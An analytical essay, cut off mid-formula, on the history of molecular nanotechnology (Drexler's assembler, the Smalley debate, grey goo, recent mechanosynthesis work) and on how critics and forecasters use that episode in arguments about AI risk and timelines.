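# The nanotechnology boom and bust as an argument against AI risk and short AI timelines

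## What molecular nanotechnology promised, and what happened to it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed manufacturing method in which programmable machines the size of molecules would build objects atom by atom. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Over the next two decades, supporters expected it to end scarcity and most disease, while others feared that self-copying machines would consume the living world. Neither happened, and nobody has built the molecular machines it depends on.

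Sceptics of current forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cite that history as a precedent. Some take it to show that AI progress will stall, some that powerful AI will arrive later than its developers predict, and some that the talk of catastrophe is misplaced. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. The usual reply to all three is that AI already works, which no molecular assembler ever did. Judging the comparison requires a fairly exact account of what Drexler proposed, why critics thought it could not work, and what laboratories produced instead.

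### The assembler and its arithmetic

Drexler observed that people, from flint axes to microchips, have handled atoms in bulk, chipping or etching away trillions at a time. He proposed to handle them individually, using a hypothetical molecular machine called an assembler. It would position reactive molecules so that they bonded where its instructions required. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his description of the assembler as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long, a tape reader behind it, and conveyors bringing in molecules.

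His best evidence was the living cell. Every cell contains ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Ribosomes are an existence proof, meaning they show that such machines are possible, but not how to build another kind or how long that will take. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) retells the plan, in which engineers would first design proteins that act as machine parts, then use machines made from those parts to build a second generation from tougher materials that could work without water.

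The promised benefits included pollution-free manufacture of anything, something close to immortality, and the settlement of the solar system (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). The engineer J. Storrs Hall and his friend Robert Freitas separately estimated that the mature technology could rebuild every building, road, factory and vehicle in the United States in a week. Works in Progress values that stock at about $80 trillion, which implies output of some $4 quadrillion a year, around 160 times US GDP at the time. Drexler attached no date to any of this. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, recalls that Drexler and two co-authors answered "No one knows" when they addressed timing in 1991.

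A machine that can build almost anything can presumably build a copy of itself. Drexler put the parts of a self-copying system at under 150 million atoms, including a simple computer, and then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, one copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If only the first machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies build too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and ten hours contain 36 doublings:

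2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

The book's figure of "over 68 billion" is correct, and so is its claim that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day. A machine made of a billion carbon atoms would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching a tonne would take 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours. At the same rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth after 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

Drexler's imagined replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals and stops doubling when the chemicals run out. In the grey goo scenario, replicators escape, feed on the living world, and copy themselves until little of it remains. This would require more than exponential growth, because the replicators would also have to survive outdoors, find their own energy and digest whatever they met. Some bacteria, Drexler noted, copy themselves about as quickly as his machine would, but they have not consumed the living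 world. He nonetheless warned that replicating assemblers, along with thinking machines, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth."

### From a popular book to a government programme

The replication figures quickly reached a general audience. In October 1987, the home-computer magazine Compute! (1987) told its readers that a replicator could use air or mud to produce 68 billion machines in about ten hours.

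Two years later, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine tip can sense and push single atoms. According to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, this took 22 hours at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. It proved that people could put atoms where they wanted them. It was much weaker evidence that they could build things from atoms, because xenon barely reacts with anything and the atoms sat where the tip left them.

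Drexler worked out the missing engineering on paper in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book analysed molecular-scale gears, bearings and motors, and whole desktop factories. One of the motors would turn 48 billion times a minute. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, rates *Nanosystems* as Drexler's best book, above *Engines of Creation*.

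Nanotechnology drew both federal funding and public warnings in 2000. In January President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal research programme with initial funding of about $500 million, and spoke of arranging atoms one by one. In April *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and he urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarming nanomachines, became a bestseller in 2002. That year the US standards agency, NIST, projected a nanotechnology market of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

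By then the word "nanotechnology" had two meanings. The NNI defined it as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which covers all nanoscale science, including fine powders and coatings that have nothing to do with assemblers. The New Atlantis observed that lawmakers who discussed the field's industrial potential had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. The double meaning also makes the trillion-dollar forecast hard to score, because the total depends on which existing products are counted as nanotechnology.

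### Fat fingers, sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought the assembler was physically impossible. He also championed nanoscale research and worried that horror stories would reduce public support for it. In *Scientific American* in September 2001 he raised two objections. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that to steer a reaction a machine must control the neighbouring atoms as well as the one it is placing, which takes several manipulators. Because manipulators are made of atoms, they can only be so thin, and a reaction site a nanometre wide has no room for them all. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would cling to the manipulator carrying it and might not come off at its destination. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes and disputes Smalley's conclusion that atomic placement "would require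 magic fingers".

Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the resulting exchange in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers, and that an assembler would work much as enzymes and ribosomes do, by positioning whole reactive molecules and letting them bond in the ordinary way.

Smalley focused on the enzymes, arguing that they need water and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials of modern industry. He asked Drexler to explain any enzyme-like chemistry he had in mind that could work without water.

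In his second answer, Drexler dropped the comparison with biology. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring reactants together in his factories, instead of enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. They would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. With well-chosen reactants, he expected millions of operations a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would change the conditions or pick another target.

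Smalley disagreed. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms must follow a path through many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few of them. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions could work this way. He closed by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children.

That last technical point is the most important one, though the rest of the quarrel tends to obscure it. The finger argument applied to a machine Drexler had not designed, so it could not show that his was impossible. But Drexler answered a question about chemistry with calculations and factory layouts. How many reactions position alone can control has to be determined by experiment, and neither man had the experimental results in 2003.

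In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), the British physicist Richard Jones granted that Drexler's machines broke no physical law, but asked how they would fare in the conditions at that scale. Illustrations of nanotechnology often show a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. The Reynolds number, Re = ρvL/μ, compares inertia with viscosity, where ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its size and μ the fluid's viscosity. It is around a billion for a full-sized submarine but about one ten-thousandth for one 100 nanometres long moving at a millimetre a second, so water would resist the tiny craft the way thick syrup would resist a swimmer. Brownian motion, the constant battering by surrounding molecules, would shake the hull and flex every part inside it. Surface forces are so strong at this size that the submarine would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

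Cells cope with these conditions by exploiting them. Their parts find one another through random jostling, and their proteins work by changing shape. Drexler had reasoned that if evolution could do so much with soft, unpromising materials, engineers should do far better with diamond. Jones took cells as evidence for nearly the opposite view, because evolution has had billions of years to fit life to nanoscale physics, and a rigid machine works against that physics.

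In 2005 he turned his doubts into six practical challenges:

1. Machine parts drawn in modelling software are nearly all surface, and their strained bonds might rearrange into some other shape.
2. The parts would have to keep close tolerances despite thermal noise.
3. Friction might waste too much energy as heat.
4. The machines needed a workable motor.
5. A factory would have to admit raw material while keeping every stray molecule out.
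6. Someone had to find a route from existing tools to the first machine.

Twenty years later, in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones judged that researchers had made little progress on them.

### How the fear of grey goo ended

At the British government's request, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering examined nanotechnology's risks. In July 2004 they reported no evidence that anyone could make self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and they urged regulators to focus on a more immediate problem, the possible toxicity of loose nanoparticles. Jones also thought grey goo was unrealistic for at least 20 years, and probably much longer, because a successful replicator would have to outcompete living things, which have been evolving to compete since life began.

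By then Drexler had withdrawn the scenario, on other grounds. He and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory bolted to a desk and fed with prepared chemicals would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard extra work of building a machine that could gather its own raw materials. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had chosen a duller name for it, and wanted people to picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead.

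Drexler retreated only in part. He still held that physical law permits runaway replication and still thought the technology dangerous, but he now stressed the danger of what people would choose to do with it under economic and military competition. The fear of runaway replication faded because experts judged that self-replicating machines were a distant prospect and Drexler found a design that did not need them, though nobody had shown that a replicator would be safe once built.

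### What the laboratories produced

Nanoscale science did lead to useful products. The mRNA vaccines against covid-19 enter cells inside lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty capsules that assemble themselves. Quantum dots, crystals 1 to 10 nanometres across whose colour depends on their size, improve the picture in many televisions and earned their discoverers the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Transistors kept shrinking until a chip held billions of them. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* counts all three as successes of the field, and puts cumulative spending by the National Nanotechnology Initiative at a little over $45 billion.

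That accounting is generous, because chipmakers had their own money and reasons to shrink transistors, and Jones was already complaining in 2004 that people credited nanotechnology with the results of long-established work on materials and colloids. None of the three products comes from a machine that places atoms one at a time. The nearest thing to Drexler's programmable matter may be DNA origami, in which researchers design strands of DNA that fold themselves into chosen shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that problems of stability, scale and manufacturing still limit its use.

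Drexler's supporters can now cite experiments. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a method from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, that inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope. Tall molecules standing on a surface serve as the tools, and a flat-tipped piece of silicon moving above them serves as the building site. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on the silicon. The team first removed the protective iodine atom from one of the tool molecules, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They lined the pair up with a prepared spot on the silicon, switched off the voltage, pressed the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, and pulled them apart,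 leaving the carbon on the silicon. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and also stacked a second pair on a first, forming a new carbon–carbon bond.

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing what Drexler and Smalley argued about in 2003. When the researchers pressed the same tool against bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials. Often it tore out a silicon atom instead, the kind of wrong reaction Smalley had predicted. Drexler had said that engineers would solve such problems by changing the reactants. The researchers did this by replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin.

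Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written for supporters of cryonics who hope that such machines will one day repair frozen patients, calls this substantial support for Drexler's central claim but concedes that it is not an assembler. Both judgments seem right. Smalley's sweeping claim of impossibility looks wrong, though his "very, very short list" of reactions is still short. The reliability Drexler expected is also a long way off. The four steps of Cowie and colleagues' eight-atom pattern succeeded at rates between 84 and 97 percent, which gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the whole pattern. A sequence of a thousand steps, each with a 97 percent success rate, would be completed without error about once in 17 trillion tries, so any larger structure depends on finding and repairing errors along the way. The work also takes place in a vacuum at cryogenic temperatures, so it does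 not answer Jones's objections about warm, wet, jostling surroundings.

### Why nobody built an assembler

Hall blames politics. In his account, which Works in Progress summarises, the planners of the NNI understood Drexler's goal, but once the government was handing out money, researchers in powders and nanotubes rushed to have their own work labelled nanotechnology. He calls this the Machiavelli Effect. His complaint has some basis, since the definition did widen and Smalley plainly wanted assemblers excluded. But it explains at most what happened in the United States. Jones points out that the American dispute did not constrain researchers in China, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong can make a scientist's career. Japan did not produce an assembler either, though it had shown interest early. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* describes a symposium that the Ministry of International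 Trade and Industry organised around a visit by Drexler in 1990.

The difficulty of the work fits the record better. CBN's programme goes back to a company that was already at work in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. It has had a corporate owner since 2017 and has also received Canadian government money. Future Timeline (2026) quotes one of its scientists, Damian Allis, who spent more than 22 years on the theory before he could report these results. A funded team that wanted Drexler's chemistry to succeed needed all that time to put 18 carbon atoms in a pattern. Having nothing to sell in the early stages was a further obstacle. Chipmakers could charge for each smaller transistor, but a partly built assembler is useless. Jones noted in 2004 that Drexler's route had no economic pressure behind it.

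Jones suspects a deeper problem, that Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology and chose a design at odds with nanoscale physics. The success of lipid nanoparticles and DNA origami supports Jones, since both rely on self-assembly. But many laboratories pursued those routes and very few tried Drexler's, so their success doesn't show that his can't work. A design can also work without copying biology, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. In 2004 Jones judged Drexler's approach "the least likely to deliver results", and the two decades since have given him no reason to change his mind.

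## How Berube, Nordmann and Jones explained the hype

The arguments about sticky fingers and thermal noise concern whether an assembler could work. Between about 2005 and 2016, several critics tried to explain why officials had forecast a trillion-dollar market, and why educated people had feared for life on Earth, when nobody had built even a crude assembler. David Berube, a communication scholar at the University of South Carolina, pointed to incentives. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann found a recurring flaw in how people reasoned about the future. Richard Jones, after years of technical argument with Drexler's supporters, concluded that a hope much older than nanotechnology drove many of them.

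Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. A hypochondriac's fear has a psychological cause, but he may still be ill. So it matters both whether each explanation fits the people in question and what, if anything, it implies about the technology.

### Who gained from exaggeration

Berube (2006), in *Nano-Hype*, followed nanotechnology from science fiction into federal budgets and the financial markets. Jones reviewed the book on his blog, in *More about Nanohype*, and summarised it as arguing that almost everyone involved had some ulterior motive to exaggerate. Scientists needed grants and companies needed venture capital. Campaigners needed publicity and the donations it brings, so predictions of disaster could raise money just as predictions of wealth could. Several chapters cover the government's promotion of the field, although Mihail Roco, the National Science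 Foundation's senior adviser for nanotechnology, wrote the foreword.

Jones liked Berube's refusal to take things at face value, but thought his search for low motives was sometimes absurd. Jones's example was Berube's suggestion that the British environmentalist Zac Goldsmith opposed genetically modified food because of his wife's business interests in organic food. Jones found this unlikely because Goldsmith had reportedly inherited £300 million.

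Jones also regretted that the book contained so little science. It presents leading chemists such as Smalley and George Whitesides as Drexler's opponents and includes little about their own research. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studies scientific communities in depth, had a different complaint in his unfavourable review for *Nature*. *On Nanohype*, another of Jones's posts, quotes Collins's view that science is "an oral culture" whose members ignore most of the papers published in their own fields. On that view, a history based on documents, like Berube's, will miss much of what scientists think.

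Berube replied in the comments on Jones's blog that he had chosen a non-academic publisher and set out to write a chronicle of events and issues. Roco had also wanted more science, he said. Berube would leave that to a scientist, and the book Collins wanted to a sociologist.

That is a reasonable defence of a chronicle, but it works less well for a book about hype, because nobody can tell how far a claim is exaggerated without knowing how much of it is true. Ratner (2007), reviewing the book for *Physics Today*, found an example of this problem. Berube had written that nanotechnology "isn't here yet", when industry was already using nanoscale effects in disk drives and nanoscale catalysts to make high-octane petrol.

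Whitesides's review for American Scientist, *Travelogues from Lilliput* (2006), was kinder. He called the book the most encyclopedic history of the field he knew, but thought its sections on hype overstated matters and gave the quarrel with Drexler more weight than it had for those involved. He defined hype as uncritical claims for potential that cannot be realised. Such claims may be self-serving, he wrote, but they may also come from excess enthusiasm or a mistake about the science. If he is right, critics can't rule out hype just because they find no self-serving motive.

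Finding a motive also has limits, because it can discredit an endorsement without showing that the endorsed claim is false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why. Suppose a reader gives the assembler a 10 percent chance of being feasible, or odds of 1 to 9. If a disinterested expert would endorse it 90 percent of the time if it were feasible and 10 percent of the time if it were not, that expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by nine and should raise the reader's estimate to 50 percent. An expert whose grant depends on endorsing it will do so in either case, so that endorsement should leave the estimate at 10 percent. The reader would need evidence about assemblers to go below that.

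Sceptics can have motives as well. Smalley worried about public support for nanoscale research, which gave him a reason to call assemblers impossible. But his fat-fingers argument did not apply to Drexler's design, and that would be true whatever his motives were.

Berube's explanation fits the boom after 2000 much better than it fits the origin of the ideas. Drexler published *Engines of Creation* 14 years before researchers could apply to the National Nanotechnology Initiative for funding. It is also hard to see what Bill Joy stood to gain by asking researchers to stop. Jones traced the visions of nanobots and universal assemblers to fringe movements outside mainstream nanoscience, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Parricide* quotes and mocks. Money can explain why grant-seekers and companies later repeated those visions, or at least did little to correct them.

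*Nano-Hype* is a book about nanotechnology, which other writers have compared to AI. Gizmodo's *Remember when nanotech was the next big thing*, for example, likens AI's position to nanotechnology's in the early 2000s.

### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Nordmann's explanation doesn't assume ulterior motives. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) is mainly about technologies for enhancing human beings, but it describes a pattern that Nordmann also saw in debates about nanotechnology and machine intelligence. A sentence begins with something that might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. Partway through, the sentence starts to treat the possibility as something that will happen, and "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

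One of his examples comes from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, which argued that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. Even someone who thinks assemblers are impossible can agree that economies built around scarcity would have to change if factories could make almost anything from cheap chemicals. But preparing now makes sense only if the machines are likely enough, and close enough, to be worth the effort, and the argument includes no reason to think they are.

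People can treat preparation for a future as a reason to expect it, even when they have no other reason. If serious people are debating the economics of abundance, for example, others may conclude that abundance is on its way. Jones set out Nordmann's case in *Against nanoethics*, writing that the demand for early ethical attention lends credence to futures whose likelihood nobody has rigorously tested. He added that the people most prone to this form of argument often have a strong intellectual or emotional stake in the outcome.

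All of this could be true even if the forecast is right. Counted from 2007, the period of 20 to 50 years only begins in 2027. Nordmann complained that people had not done the work of finding out. He contrasted their haste with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also distinguished physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (what people can build). Drexler's calculations mostly concern physical possibility, but a government deciding whether to reorganise its economy needs to know what is technically possible.

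*Against nanoethics* lists several practical remedies that Nordmann proposed. They include a report by a scientific academy on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility, and a review by historians and statisticians of the claim that technology in general grows exponentially, both of which would have examined the "if" directly.

In a 2007 collection on nanoethics, the editors defended early foresight. They argued that even if advanced nanotechnology is a remote possibility, its effects could be so disruptive that they deserve thought in advance, and that raising some irrelevant concerns is better than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, replied that this argument overlooks the attention taken from other issues. Ethicists who discuss devices that read thoughts are not discussing deep-brain stimulation, which already helps patients with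 Parkinson's disease but can alter their moods and even personalities.

The disagreement comes down to an inequality. Early work on a remote technology is worth doing when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the technology arrives, B is the benefit of having prepared for it, and C is the value of whatever else the same people would have done with their time. The editors stress that B is large, and Nordmann and Rip stress that C is too. Neither side supplies p, which has to come from the physics and chemistry. A very large B can justify some work even when p is small, so "speculative" is not by itself an objection.

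C may also be smaller than Nordmann and Rip suppose. They treat the supply of ethical attention as fixed, but by their own count nanotechnology had led to a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports within six years. They answer that this new market produced an "over-supply of speculative ethics", which is Berube's explanation applied to ethicists. Still, speculation was sometimes useful. Worry about grey goo took only a few people's time, and it helped lead Drexler and Phoenix to a factory design with no free-living replicators.

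Nordmann also applied his scheme to AI, where it looks weakest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that picturing 2050 without human-level AI means making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann called this a slide from uncertainty to treating both outcomes as equally likely, and described the prospect of such AI as incredible. But Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility, and it no longer looks incredible, whether or not it is realised by 2050. The scheme can show that an argument lacks a premise, but not that the premise is false, and people at the time may struggle to tell a fantasy from an early warning.

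### The hope of transcendence

Jones also thought *Nano-Hype* paid oddly little attention to ideology for a book about politics, since strong and unusual creeds drove many people in the debate. One was transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology. Jones collected his essays on transhumanism in *Against Transhumanism*, a free 54-page e-book released in January 2016.

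He argued that molecular nanotechnology belongs with two other transhumanist expectations, mind uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer) and the singularity (the predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves ever faster). *Against transhumanism* (2016), his round-up of reactions to the book, repeats his central claim that these expectations are more "the fulfillments of ancient human desires" for plenty and everlasting life than extrapolations from current trends. He traced transhumanism back to Russian Cosmists such as Nikolai Fedorov and British Marxist scientists such as J. D. Bernal.

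The three expectations also depend on one another. *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the post behind the book's chapter on uploading, begins with the problem of mapping the brain, which has about 100 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion connections. When Jones wrote, scientists had completely mapped only one nervous system, that of a microscopic worm with 300 neurons. Tracing the finest fibres requires cutting the brain into very thin slices and viewing them with an electron microscope, so the brain must be dead first. Jones reports that supporters who accept this turn to nanobots that would crawl through a living brain and read it from the inside. Their hope of uploading then depends on their hope for nanotechnology.

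Even a complete map of a brain would leave out the electrical and chemical state that distinguishes a living brain from a dead one. Engineers can simulate a phone's processor without tracking its atoms because they designed its logic to be unaffected by small physical differences. The brain wasn't designed that way, and its activity constantly changes its own connections. Jones argues that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule, since proteins act as switches by changing shape in response to their surroundings. A true simulation would therefore have to run at the molecular scale, which is beyond any foreseeable computer. He is certain that nobody alive today will be uploaded, but he suggests only tentatively that quantum randomness might make uploading impossible in principle.

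Jones's argument is weakest where he infers from molecules doing the processing that a simulation must include them. Cells replace most of the proteins at a synapse within days or weeks, yet memories can last a lifetime, so some of what makes a person must survive at a coarser level than individual molecules. But nobody knows how to specify that level well enough to copy it, and that is sufficient for his conclusion about people now living.

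After making his technical case, Jones explains why some people believe otherwise. He blames metaphors taken too literally, over-optimistic forecasts, confusion between evolved and designed systems, and above all wishful thinking about death. He is right to put the technical case first, because its strength doesn't depend on whether transhumanists fear dying.

Jones drew on the work of the rhetorician Dale Carrico. In *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015), Carrico argues that much of the appeal of transhumanist and singularitarian beliefs never came from their technical claims, so exposing errors in those claims will not dispel it. That may be true of some believers, but it doesn't describe Drexler well, since he published detailed designs, or the chemists who spent two decades trying to make his reactions work.

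Jones's explanation also accounts for the promises better than the fears. A longing for plenty and eternal life does not obviously lead anyone to expect grey goo. Jones describes transhumanists as millenarian, and millenarian movements have often expected destruction before paradise, but many people who feared the technology, including Joy, were not hoping for paradise.

The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco agreed with a surprising amount of the book. In *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, Prisco (2016) accepted that uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for anyone now alive, and found Jones's predictions more plausible than those of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity. But he disagreed with Jones about what is eventually possible. He argued that the brain obeys physical laws, and that if a mind needs some special material to run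 on, engineers can learn to make it. He also rejected the charge that transhumanists think technology develops by itself, writing that people like him make plans rather than predictions. This only partly answers Jones, because anyone who adopts a plan is betting that it can work, and Jones's objections are reasons to doubt that it can.

Prisco doesn't fit well with the theory that hope produces the forecasts. He calls his outlook openly religious and looks forward to future technologies that resurrect the dead, which is a strong wish for transcendence. Yet he expects molecular nanotechnology and uploading to come only in the time of "our grandchildren, or theirs".

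## How the comparison was turned on AI

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where speakers grouped molecular nanotechnology with AI. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the presenters thought nuclear war would not kill everyone, but nanotechnology or a self-improving AI could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke about machines that would rewrite their own code. Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described desktop factories that could make weapons as easily as water filters, and expected them within a couple of decades.

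Participants also answered an informal survey. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100 and published the medians, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
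| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

By 2008 the participants, like Drexler, worried much more about deliberate misuse of nanotechnology than about accidents, which would include grey goo. They also seem to have thought that any AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone, because they gave the two outcomes the same probability.

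Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They did not say how many people answered, and they left out blank responses, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risks are also more likely than most to expect a catastrophe. But nobody can yet say that the estimates were wrong, because if a 5 percent risk were spread evenly from 2008 to 2100, the chance of it not happening by the end of 2026 would be about 99 percent. The survey does show that people who feared AI in 2008 were at least as afraid of a nanotechnology machine that nobody had built.

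Writers have since drawn several arguments from the nanotechnology episode, and they support quite different conclusions:

| Version | Premises | Conclusion | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Some people who predict catastrophe from AI once predicted it from nanotechnology, and were wrong. | Their predictions about AI deserve less weight. | Whom to trust |
| Recurring panic | New technologies keep provoking fears of doom, which keep coming to nothing. | The fear of AI will come to nothing too. | Danger |
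| Shared belief | The movement that expected assemblers also expected superintelligence, out of the same hopes, and assemblers never came. | Forecasts of superintelligence deserve similar doubt. | Whom to trust and, indirectly, timelines |
| Missing tool | Some AI catastrophes require molecular nanotechnology, which may be unbuildable. | Those catastrophes may be impossible. | Danger |
| Failed metaphor | Nanoscale science survived the loss of its public image because its products did not depend on it. AI's do. | Disappointment would hurt AI more. | Investment and, through it, timelines |
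| Governance | Early public engagement helped nanotechnology. | AI needs more of it. | What to do |

### Yudkowsky's forecast

The best-known example in the track-record argument is an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999, when he was about 20. He pointed out that machines could already produce any DNA sequence and that probes could place single atoms. He wrote that Drexler was giving a ballpark date of 2013 for nanotechnology, but added, "My own guess would be no later than 2010". He considered its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first.

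The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, revived the passage after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought the old forecast informative because, like the new one, it gave an unusually high probability of imminent doom from an emerging technology. He added that Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject in 1999, that it was unclear when he had changed his mind, and that 20 was not all that young. As Garfinkel understands it, Yudkowsky's institute was also founded in large part because of fear of nanotechnology. It first set out to build a superintelligent AI because its founders saw no other way to manage nanotechnology in time.

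Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it was unfair to hold him to what he wrote at that age, particularly since he had disowned it. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His defenders also objected that a critic can make anyone look bad by selecting only their failures. Garfinkel had already called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky.

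The disavowal helps Yudkowsky somewhat, since a forecaster who recognises a mistake is less likely to repeat it, but the forecast remains part of his record. Garfinkel knew of no public writing in which Yudkowsky had taken such misses into account, although a defender pointed to a later dialogue where Yudkowsky calls his younger self plainly wrong.

Some commenters disagreed about how to use a track record. One argued that for anyone opening up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that readers should discount Yudkowsky's probabilities but still take his ideas seriously. Another answered that the probabilities affect decisions. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is 50 percent, it matters in one out of two.

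Garfinkel's conclusion is modest enough to withstand these objections. He asked people not to defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He did not argue that AI was safe or far off. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he called "still extremely high".

By late 2026 the track-record argument was also being used against people who had dismissed AI. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) contrasts people who called AI a con, and were wrong for a decade, with people who made wild-sounding predictions and were right. The second group's record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will be able to do, but a weaker reason to accept their predictions of catastrophe, because a person can be right about how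 capable a technology will become and wrong about its effects. Bregman's two groups also leave little room for someone like Jones, who accepts that AI has made huge progress but still doubts much of what people expect from it.

### One panic after another

In *Techno-pipe dreams*, an essay for *Aeon*, the science writer Philip Ball finds Joy's warnings of 2000 remarkably similar to what some Silicon Valley leaders now say about AI. He describes grey goo as the "golem" of the late 1990s and superintelligent AI as today's. The essay's subheading is a warning not to be tricked again. But Ball also remarks that AI "didn't seem to be getting very far" at the time. That makes the precedent less clear-cut than he suggests, because anyone who had dismissed AI's future on that basis would have made a serious mistake.

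The Irish columnist Marie Boran (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, gives a longer list of technology scares. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" that might soon take control. In 1992 an English professor coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times*, and a decade of alarm about genetically modified crops followed. Boran cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of media coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. She expects a columnist in three decades to look back on a "Great AI Panic".

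Gaskell's finding helps explain why fears spread, but a widely publicised danger can still be real. The computer scare doesn't belong on a list of fears that came to nothing. People in the 1940s worried that thinking machines would take control, as people do now, so counting that fear as refuted assumes that today's worry is wrong.

That leaves grey goo, modified food and the Victorian belief, which Boran also mentions, that cycling would drive women mad. Three cases are very few. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event from past cases when nothing else is known. If the event happened in s of n cases, the chance that it happens in the next is

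(s + 1) / (n + 2)

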